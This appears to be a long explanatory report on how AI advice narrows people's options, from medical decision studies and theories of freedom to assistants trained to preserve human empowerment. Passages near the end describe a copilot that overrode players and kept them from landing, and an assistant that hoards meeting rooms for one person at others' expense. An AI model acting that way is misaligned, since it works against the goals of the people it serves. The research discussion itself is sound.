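Prediction sets can still help. Hullman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on labelling images in which people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. They also suggest that researchers pay more attention to the quality of people's decisions and less to coverage, which is how often the set contains the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues take this approach by choosing ε according to how well people perform, but their method doesn't guarantee how often the best action remains available.

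### One treatment, several, or some to avoid

Medical AI usually advises doctors without restricting their choices, so it narrows only the options they consider. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

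In the experiment, 228 critical care physicians in the United States each decided how to treat four to six complex cases based on real patients. For each case, they chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. One group saw the treatment the AI recommended, another saw two or three treatments to consider, and a third saw one to three to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without AI. Five experts had rated every treatment in advance, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

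| What the AI showed | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The recommendation's advantages over no AI (p = 0.077) and over options to consider (p = 0.14) could be due to chance. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that one recommendation works better than a list of treatments to avoid, but it doesn't establish that any of this advice was better than no advice. When Sivaraman and colleagues used the experts' full seven-point ratings, as they had originally planned, the one significant difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

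Without AI advice, doctors made the optimal choice less than half the time, so there was plenty of room for it to help. As a group, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient. Much of this variety consisted of worse treatments, though variety in a group's choices can be valuable in other settings, such as when laboratories are looking for a new drug.

However, the AI was least reliable in the cases where doctors might most want help narrowing their options. It recommended whichever treatment had the lowest death rate among the 100 most similar past patients. Using the records of 6,928 patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that following the AI would have led to better outcomes overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not for patients who had several very different treatments that seemed viable.

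### How doctors adapted poor advice

Doctors who saw one recommendation made optimal choices far more often than they would have by always following it. This was partly because they ignored bad advice, but they also often chose a treatment close to the recommended one. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called two treatments adjacent if they were one step apart. For example, a doctor might accept the AI's advice on fluids but add a vasopressor.

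With AI, doctors chose an adjacent treatment more often when the recommendation was poor (38.8%, compared with 25.5% without AI) and less often when it was good (21.3%, compared with 48.7%). The increase was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was, so doctors seem to have had some sense of when to modify the advice. Modifying poor advice also helped, because adjacent treatments were then much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

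For one patient, the share of doctors who planned to give a vasopressor only if fluids didn't work rose by 24 percentage points. The AI's recommendation apparently led doctors to this plan, even though the AI could not have recommended it. Its options didn't include treatments that depend on how the patient responds.

Doctors did not always distinguish good AI advice from poor advice. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor. When the AI listed several treatments, doctors also chose those treatments more often, but showed no sign of telling good lists from poor ones. A warning could also remove a good option from consideration, even though doctors were free to ignore it. When the AI told them to avoid a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

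Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation takes little effort to understand, so doctors can spend more effort on the patient. Some doctors who were shown several options found it confusing or frustrating when the AI suggested very different treatments. Only seven doctors wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. The researchers suggest showing one recommendation first and letting doctors open a longer list if they want.

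The explanation is plausible, but Sivaraman and colleagues added the analysis of adjacent treatments after collecting the data. Adapting the AI's advice may also work better for treatments than for diagnoses. A doctor can give a little more fluid than the AI recommends, but if the AI suggests the wrong disease, there may be no small adjustment that leads to the right one.

### Making the list of diagnoses longer

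A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. It is one of the few sets of options that people routinely write down, so researchers can directly observe how AI changes what they consider.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, published in *Nature*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had 20 physicians work on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, one physician listed possible diagnoses unaided and then revised the list using search engines and other standard resources. Another also started unaided but could use both those resources and AMIE, a medical language model from Google, to revise the list.

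| | Average number of diagnoses | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis first on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 6.4 | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| With search | 6.9 | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| With AMIE | 7.6 | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 10 | 59.1% | 29.2% |

With AMIE, individual physicians listed more possible diagnoses, and some of the additions were useful. Specialists who knew the full case rated the lists made with AMIE as more comprehensive and more appropriate than those made with search. Physicians added the right diagnosis after initially missing it in 73 cases with AMIE and 37 with search. In each group, they dropped the right diagnosis from about a dozen lists when revising them.

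The last column shows a limit to this benefit, since physicians ranked the right diagnosis first only slightly more often with AMIE than with search. AMIE mostly helped them think of the right diagnosis, without making them much better at recognizing it as the most likely one. That can still help a patient, because a doctor has to think of a condition to order a test for it, but doesn't have to consider it the most likely.

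These cases are unlike most medical work because the journal chose them as puzzles, and each report contains enough clues for a specialist to solve it. AMIE's accuracy is also out of date, because Google built it on PaLM 2, which newer models surpassed long ago. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

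Greater accuracy makes a short list safer, because the AI leaves out the right diagnosis less often. But Microsoft's figures compare AI with doctors working without it, so they don't show how well doctors would do with the AI's list. AMIE's results suggest that doctors might not get the full benefit.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Physicians with AMIE would have included the right diagnosis more often if they had copied its list. McDuff and colleagues suggest that they did worse than AMIE partly because of anchoring, since they tended to stick to their original lists. The study had them write those lists before they saw AMIE's, which may have encouraged this. Thinking first can protect people's own ideas from the AI's influence, as it did in Dong and Yakura's experiment on metaphors, but it can also make them slower to accept a better idea from the AI.

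Doctors can also anchor on the AI's suggestions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* by asking 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with output from GPT-4. GPT-4 gave either a single diagnosis, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

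AI advice with step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a list of diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The list contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, so radiologists were often shown the right diagnosis and didn't choose it.

Here, a list of alternatives seems to have made radiologists more likely to fix on one answer, when it should have made them less likely to. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those given a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning did so 25% to 31% of the time. Perhaps the list made the AI look thorough, and so made its first choice more convincing.

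These percentages rest on only a few cases. The AI's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning, and these were not all the same cases. A radiologist could have made the same mistake without the AI. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from the AI being right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

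Experience affects how much a list of AI suggestions helps. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five rare blood disease cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis alone, revised it after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and could revise it again after reading the model's reasoning. Junior doctors and those from other specialties improved significantly, and their results were no longer clearly different from the blood specialists'. The specialists did not improve significantly. They had done well from the start, so they probably needed the suggestions less.

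Yu and colleagues also found that when the list left out the right disease, physicians' answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. They take this as evidence that biased suggestions can mislead doctors. But the analysis grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, and an unchanged answer may only mean that the list was no help. The estimate is also extremely imprecise (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to almost 5,900). The result is good evidence that doctors rarely find the right disease when the AI's list leaves it out, but much weaker evidence that the list led them away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have made.

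## When is having fewer options a loss of freedom?

A shorter list of options can help people choose well and still leave them less free. Whether it reduces their freedom depends on which options are missing, how much those differed from the ones that remain, and how likely the person was to want them. It also depends on who shortened the list and how. A fall in collective diversity is a separate matter, because it can do harm even when nobody in the group has lost any freedom.

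### A ranking by number alone

Economists usually approach the question by comparing menus, which are sets of options from which a person can choose one. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three axioms for ranking menus by how much freedom they offer. The first, indifference, is that all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none offers a choice. The second, monotonicity, is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third, independence, is that adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change how the menus compare.

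Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they allow only one ranking, by the number of options. Suppose a café might serve coffee, tea, juice or water. Indifference makes a menu with only coffee tie with a menu with only tea. Independence preserves the tie when juice is added to both, so "coffee or juice" ties with "tea or juice". More steps like this show that every pair of drinks ties with every other pair, and every trio with every other trio. Monotonicity ranks "coffee or tea" above coffee alone, and adding juice to both menus shows that three drinks beat two. The same reasoning applies to menus of any size, whatever the drinks are.

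Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that it is absurd to separate how free we are from what we prefer, as Peragine and Romero-Medina (2001) put it in *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity*. If only the number of options matters, three terrible options give a person more freedom than one good one.

Foster (2010) shows in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* that most of the trouble comes from indifference. Even if monotonicity requires only that a second option doesn't reduce freedom, and independence requires only that adding the same option to two menus doesn't reverse their order, the remaining rankings all count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. A limit makes sense, since a reader gains little from a ten-thousandth novel, but these rankings still ignore what the options are.

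### Three menus and five rankings

Suppose a graduate could be offered one of three sets of jobs. The first has three dangerous jobs: clearing asbestos without a mask, diving without a safety line, and driving a lorry with failing brakes. The second has three jobs teaching maths in the same town, which differ only in details such as the commute. The third has one of those teaching jobs and a job as a civil engineer.

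| How to judge the menu | Three hazardous jobs | Three teaching jobs | Teaching or engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value of the best option to someone who wants to teach | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of options a reasonable person might want | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Variety | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Flexibility | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Each row ranks the menus in a different order. The best-option row follows standard economics, which values a menu only for what the person will choose from it. Hazardous jobs that the person wouldn't choose therefore add no value, but someone who will choose teaching also loses nothing if every other career disappears.

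Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that the value of a choice depends on what a reasonable person might prefer. Pattanaik and Xu's later version counts the options that reasonable people might pick from the menu itself. All three hazardous jobs could then count, because people limited to that menu might reasonably disagree about which was least bad. The table follows Romero-Medina's alternative, which counts only the options that reasonable people might pick if every job were available.

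The variety row applies an idea from Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, who were writing about species. They add up the values of all the attributes that at least one member of a set has:

diversity = Σ (value of each attribute found in the set)

An attribute that several options share counts only once. The table gives each kind of work a value of 1 and each particular job a value of 0.1, so the three teaching jobs score 1 + 0.3. This captures the intuition that a blue bus adds little to a choice of transport that already includes a red bus. But the hazardous jobs score highest because they differ so much from each other. Giving unattractive kinds of work a value of zero would fix that, but the measure would then depend on people's preferences again.

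David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explained why someone might value options they don't currently want. People often choose a menu before they know what they will want from it. In a simple version, the menu's value is

V = Σ (probability of each future taste × value of the best option given that taste)

Suppose the graduate is equally likely to end up preferring teaching or engineering. The preferred career would be worth 10 to them, the other 4, and a hazardous job nothing. If only teaching jobs are open, they can expect 7 on average, but if both careers are open, they get 10 whichever they end up preferring.

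Flexibility seems the best single guide of the five because it accounts for both quality and difference without a separate rule for each. Peragine and Romero-Medina reach something similar in a different way, by keeping only the options a person might choose and then counting groups of similar ones. Flexibility also helps explain when counting is reasonable. Foster describes a version by the economist Kenneth Arrow that can reduce to counting options if every possible ranking of them is equally likely. Counting therefore suits someone who knows nothing about what the person will want.

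By the same reasoning, the better an assistant knows someone, the more options it can leave out. If there is a 50% chance that the graduate wants engineering, removing it lowers the expected value by 3 points, but if the chance is 5%, the loss is only 0.3. However, the assistant may be overconfident, and the graduate's tastes can change. *Measuring freedom, and its value*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, argues that freedom matters partly because it lets people improve their preferences through learning. A graduate who never hears about engineering has little chance of finding out that they would enjoy it.

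### Is choice valuable for its own sake?

On Kreps's account, an option that a person will certainly never take is worth nothing. Sen disagrees in his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987). He compares someone who fasts with someone who starves for lack of food. Neither eats, but only the first could have eaten. If the food disappears, that person can no longer fast. Sen also imagines choosing *The Times* from several newspapers, but perhaps reading no newspaper at all if the government allowed only *The Times*. An option that someone turns down can therefore affect what their choice means to them.

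Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that choice has no value for its own sake, because the conditions it would have to meet contradict each other. In the paper's insurance examples, a rational person could prefer to buy insurance or to go without it, so being free to do either should be worth more, as freedom, than having to buy it. Gustafsson then adds free insurance, which every rational person would prefer to both.

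Adding an option shouldn't make the choice less valuable, so the menu of three is worth at least as much as the menu of two. But no rational person would take either of the old options when insurance is free, so the menu of three is worth no more, as freedom, than free insurance alone. This implies that someone forced to take free insurance has a more valuable freedom of choice than someone forced to buy it, even though neither has any choice.

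One reply is that even an option nobody should take adds something, because turning it down can be meaningful. Turning down a bribe, for example, shows something about a person only if they could have taken it. This reply would be hard for Sen to accept. Gustafsson quotes him as saying that a second car much like the first, but with a defective gearbox, doesn't strictly expand a person's opportunities.

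The dispute matters less for ordinary shortlists than it might seem, because Gustafsson agrees that freedom of choice often helps people get better outcomes. On both views, an assistant does no harm by leaving out the car with the defective gearbox, but it does harm by leaving engineering off an undecided graduate's shortlist.

### Having enough options

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a different standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that to be autonomous, or to shape their own life, a person needs an adequate range of options, but not the largest possible range. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing more important. Raz also imagines a woman on a desert island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal. Her decisions matter enormously, but they all have to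 be about staying alive. Raz considers neither person autonomous, however many choices they make in a day.

For Raz, an adequate range of options must include both small and large decisions, and the options must differ. He thinks a choice among hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice compared with one between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. The options must also be good enough. As Gustafsson explains, Raz connects the value of choosing to the different kinds of value that different options can offer.

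By this standard, a film service that shows someone 50 titles instead of 150 probably takes away no autonomy, while an assistant that hides the only alternative to major surgery may take away a lot. The standard is vague about how much is enough, so reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line. It also seems to permit too much, since a government could ban one person's chosen career and still leave them an adequate range of options. Raz deals with such cases by also requiring independence, so coercion and manipulation can violate a person's autonomy whatever options remain.

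The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) that extra options can make people worse off. Considering them takes effort, but an extra option can also change a person's situation even if they decide instantly. Once people can choose something, others can hold them responsible for the result and press them to choose what others consider right. Prenatal tests, for example, made it possible to blame parents for declining them.

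These are stronger grounds for limiting options than choice overload, which experiments have not consistently found. But they don't show that someone else should do the limiting, because a person may want fewer options and still want to decide which ones to give up.

### Learning to want what is on offer

Accounts of freedom based on preferences face a problem when the available options change what people prefer. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If freedom depends on having the option one likes best, the ban made Bob less free, but he recovered his freedom by changing his mind. Most political philosophers reject that conclusion. Sen similarly argues that when a disabled person has come to terms with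 being unable to move about, their contentment doesn't show that they are free to do so.

Asking what a reasonable person would want could solve the problem, because medicine is still reasonable to want, but people disagree about what is reasonable. Another approach derives a person's reasonable preferences from their deeper values, but Costella points out that people may not know how they would rank the options by each of their values, let alone be able to tell a researcher.

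Costella's own solution is to ask whether an option helps people express themselves. Choosing a job expresses something only if the person could have turned down other jobs that differ from it in meaningful ways. Bob the contented farmer can no longer show that he prefers farming to medicine, so he has lost something even though he has the job he now wants. This account explains how a contented person can still lose freedom, and it doesn't require agreement about which careers are reasonable. However, it covers only one reason for valuing options. For a patient who loses access to a treatment, being unable to receive it is a more urgent problem than being unable to turn it down.

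Preferences that adapt in this way also differ from preferences that change through experience. Someone who watches several documentaries and dislikes them has learned something, whereas someone who stops wanting them because they never see any has not. The ban made medicine unavailable. An algorithm that stops recommending documentaries doesn't go that far, but it could have much the same effect on what people want. The response to Pinterest's redesign suggests, though, that such indifference may be weak.

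### Steering without removing anything

How a person came to have or choose an option can matter as much as the options themselves. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher although she might have preferred civil engineering. In one version, society has already ruled out engineering and most other careers as unsuitable for women (agenda manipulation). In the others, a village chieftain presses her to adopt his preferences (preference manipulation), or an official chooses for her (choice manipulation). Foster argues that such a process could change how we judge the outcome even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

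AI systems could do all three by filtering options, persuading people or acting for them. But Jill never agreed to let the official choose, whereas someone who asks an agent to book a hotel has decided to hand over that choice. If they can take it back, delegating may be a use of their freedom rather than a loss of it.

Ranking is harder to judge because it removes no options. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend steering people towards better choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. A cafeteria might put fruit at eye level and cake further away. They argue that anyone who still wants cake can take it, and that something has to be at eye level.

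Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that autonomy includes control over one's own evaluations and choices. A label listing the cake's sugar content supports this control because it gives people a reason to consider. A nudge that works because people tend to take whatever is nearest may weaken this control, even though they can still choose the cake.

The disagreement is partly about what autonomy is. If autonomy only requires options to remain open, nudges don't harm it, but neither would manipulating someone so skilfully that they never want the other options. Hausman and Welch therefore seem right that autonomy involves more. Some option also has to come first, but that doesn't justify every order, such as a list of hotels that puts the one paying the most commission at the top.

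Still, some kinds of steering are more worrying than others. A list sorted by price interferes very little with a person's judgement, because they can see how it works and sort it another way. Karen Yeung argues in *"Hypernudge"* (2017) that systems that use personal data to adjust continually to each individual are much more powerful than a cafeteria display. They are also harder to notice, since nobody else sees the same list. Steering has probably infringed a person's autonomy if they would object to the reason an option came first and had no easy way to discover it.

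### When everyone chose freely

A loss of variety can harm a population without reducing any member's freedom. Suppose 1,000 farmers can each plant any of five kinds of potato, and each kind has an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year. If all the farmers choose the tastiest kind, there is a 10% chance that the whole region loses its crop. If they divide evenly among the five kinds, that chance is one in 100,000. Each farmer's risk is 10% in both cases, so none has a personal reason to plant something else. When they all plant the tastiest kind, nobody has restricted their options or misled them, but the region is much more likely to go hungry.

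In the Spotify experiment, personalized recommendations narrowed the range of podcasts each person chose but made different people's choices less alike. People can complain about lost autonomy only if someone has interfered with their own options or judgement, while anyone who objects to a loss of collective diversity has to show that the group needed the variety.

One argument that groups need diverse views goes back to John Stuart Mill, who thought people could approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing every variety of opinion on it. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) apply this to AI and argue that groups solve problems better when their members reason differently. They add that unusual language carries information. For example, missing words and simplified grammar can be early signs of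 Alzheimer's disease, and an AI system that polishes a person's writing may remove them.

Rare cases can also matter more than their number suggests. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, gives examples such as outliers that lead scientists to new ideas, and unusual situations that determine whether a self-driving car is safe. Rios-Sialer also argues that minorities suffer most from homogenization. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku by default made the nurse a woman in a heterosexual relationship. One such story does no harm, but if most new stories follow the same pattern, some people will rarely find anyone like themselves in fiction.

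Finally, convergence can reduce the options of people who come later. Raz observes that many valuable options depend on social practices that no individual can create alone. Nobody can join an amateur orchestra in a town where everyone else has given up music, even if each former player freely decided to stop. This is the strongest link between collective diversity and freedom, because some people's choices remove options from others. It applies much more to practices that need other participants, such as languages and crafts, than to brands of consumer products.

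Less variety can also be good for people. Sourati and colleagues accept in the same article that too much diversity makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect. People also benefit when everyone uses the same road signs or the same units for drug doses. Some variety is error, including many of the differences among the sepsis doctors' treatments.

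These arguments support standardizing the things people need to share, such as spelling or the format of a medical record, but not what people write about or which treatments researchers investigate. But the same tool often does both, as when autocomplete helped Indian participants write faster but made their essays more like American ones.

A group's need for variety doesn't settle who should give something up to provide it. Telling the non-native writers in Dong and Yakura's study to work without AI would protect the variety of the group's metaphors, but the writers would lose their higher ratings and some of their freedom. It would be fairer to ask the companies that build the assistants to make the suggestions more varied, because the writers could then keep the help.

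## Can an assistant be trained to keep a person's options open?

An assistant can be trained to keep a person's options open in simple settings. Researchers have trained assistants to give a person more control over what happens next, without telling the assistants what the person wants. One assistant nearly doubled the rate at which players landed a simulated spacecraft, and programmers preferred another to an ordinary code assistant. However, people can gain control over things they don't care about, and an assistant that gives one person more control can leave someone else with less. A newer proposal addresses both problems, but researchers have tested it only in a small simulated world with one simulated person.

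### Control in bits

Most of this work uses a measure from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the message is the person's choice of action, and what arrives is the outcome:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

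A is the action, S is the outcome, H(S) is the entropy of the outcome, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions.

Suppose a lift has four buttons that lead to four different floors. If someone presses each button equally often, the floor has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty. Their empowerment is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a fault makes two buttons lead to the same floor, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, even though the lift still has four buttons.

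Empowerment also depends on how reliably a person's actions lead to particular outcomes. If every button took the lift to a random floor, the number of reachable floors would still be four, but empowerment would be zero because the person's choice of button would make no difference.

A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), proposed empowerment as a general drive for animals and robots that have no specific task. It describes empowerment as measuring the options "available and visible" to an agent, since outcomes that the agent can't tell apart don't count separately. But an outcome only has to be visible after it happens. Someone who has never noticed the fourth button has the same empowerment as someone who uses it every day, so empowerment measures the available set, not the consideration set.

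*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) defines effective empowerment as how much information a person's current action carries about future states, given how that person usually behaves. The measure is added up over time, with later moments counting for less. In the faulty lift, someone who presses all four buttons equally often has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits, slightly below the maximum of 1.58, while someone who always presses the same button has none.

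Researchers can estimate effective empowerment from observed behaviour, without searching through everything a person might have done. It is also closer to the consideration set, the options a person actually considers, because an option the person never uses doesn't raise the score. But a person with fixed habits scores zero however many options they have.

### Doors, blocks and a lunar lander

An assistant can help by guessing what a person wants, but it may guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

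They tested the idea in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials for each method.

| How the assistant decided what to move | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
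| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

When the assistants that guessed goals failed, it was because they had put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited. The assistant learned nothing new from this, so neither moved again. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but it was slower. Guessing works better when the assistant has a short list of goals that includes the right one.

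Du and colleagues then ran an experiment with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each position and used the variance of the lander's final positions instead. People landed 17% of the time with a copilot rewarded only for successful play, and 33% of the time when the copilot also got a small bonus for this variance.

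The second copilot seems to have helped by keeping the lander slow and steady, which made it easier to steer. Players rated it significantly better at making parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said it stabilized the lander but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

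When Du and colleagues made the bonus for keeping options open too large, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing. A lander in the air can still come down in many places, and landing ends that choice. Many worthwhile choices also reduce later options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer options for holidays after having a child. An assistant trained only to keep options open would discourage the family from having the child.

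The variance shortcut also worked badly in more complicated settings. Myers and colleagues compared it with their own method, which trains an assistant on effective empowerment, in a cooperative cooking game called Overcooked. The assistants played with a simulated player that imitated people, not with real people. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the effective empowerment method, 5 with the variance shortcut and 69 with an assistant that moved at random. The effective empowerment method also scored highest in the other two kitchens.

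### Finishing the obvious and leaving the rest

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Such an assistant may write a long block that is mostly right, and a programmer who accepts it then has to find and fix the part where it guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only what the programmer would obviously write next, and to stop when there was a real decision to make.

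Their method, called Empower, starts with a finished program and cuts it off at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely the rest of the program was, given the part before the cut. The method picks the longest continuation for which

−log₂ (probability of the continuation) < η

where η (eta) is a threshold. The assistant learns to write exactly that much and then stop. Nobody has to rate its suggestions, because the training examples come from existing programs.

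Suppose the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 97% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 83%, and all four together 25%. In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, which corresponds to a cut-off of 80%. The assistant would therefore write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Predictability is connected to empowerment because a predictable action can't have much influence. A person's next word can't carry more information about the rest of the text than the entropy of that word, so if the word was almost certain anyway, the person loses very little control by letting the assistant write it.

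Predictability is an unreliable guide to which choices matter. A word can be hard to predict without mattering, such as the name of a variable, so the assistant may stop at trivial choices. A more serious problem arises when a choice matters but has a popular default. If most programmers use the same library for a task, the assistant may fill it in for someone who would have preferred another, and different people's programs would become more alike. The model's prediction may also be a poor fit for the person using it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first when Indian writers were writing about a festival.

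In simulations on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192%, to nearly three times the rate with an assistant trained on continuations regardless of how predictable they were. The simulated programmer was Gemma 3, which had also written the programs used for training, but Empower still had the highest success rate when Llama 3.3 played the programmer. The comparison included assistants limited to 10 or 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), so shorter suggestions alone don't explain Empower's advantage.

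Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people each work on a programming problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the special training, and the other was the same language model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
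| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the last two differences. Participants still ignored more than nine in ten of Empower's suggestions. They deleted less of what they accepted, perhaps partly because the suggestions were about half as long.

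The assistant in this study was also much less restrained than the one in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues set η to 4, a value that people in a pilot study had tended to prefer. This lowered the cut-off from 80% to about 6%, so in the example above, the assistant would have gone on to write the fourth piece. The study is therefore good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts them less, but weaker evidence that they want one that stops at every real decision.

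People's liking for an assistant doesn't show that it leaves them with more control, either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. A student may enjoy having an assistant write all the obvious code but never learn to write it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, gives high scores to those that guide students towards an answer without giving it away, partly because learning helps people shape their future.

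Ellis and colleagues experimented only on competitive programming problems, which are short and have clear right answers. Everyday software differs in style and difficulty, and may require a better model for judging what is predictable.

### Control over the wrong things

Being able to reach more outcomes helps a person only if they want some of those outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant can maximize someone's empowerment and still leave them unable to achieve any of their goals.

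In one example, a person has four possible goals and three turns. The assistant can connect their controls either to the goals or to a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing on each turn, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits. With the goals, they can reach any of the four on any of the three turns, or reach none, which gives 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board.

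Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people achieve what they want on average. But the proof assumes that a person's wishes are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, so that someone is as likely to care about a pattern of switches as about anything else. People's wishes are not like that, and counting options is a justified measure of freedom only under much the same assumption.

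Control is also of little use to someone who doesn't know how to exercise it. Suppose an electrician wires the lift's four buttons to the wrong floors. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because each button leads reliably to a different floor, but a passenger who trusts the labels will never reach the right one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work that made this point about keyboard keys. A passenger could learn the new wiring after a few rides, but people often can't learn about a medical treatment or a mortgage by trial and error.

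### When helping one person restricts another

Most research on empowering assistants involves one assistant and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. The paper gives the example of an AI system that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their own work.

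They measured the harm as

loss = bystander's effective empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's effective empowerment with the trained assistant

with both terms added up over the whole simulation. Counting the places the bystander could reach would miss some of this loss, because a place may remain reachable only when someone else happens to clear the way.

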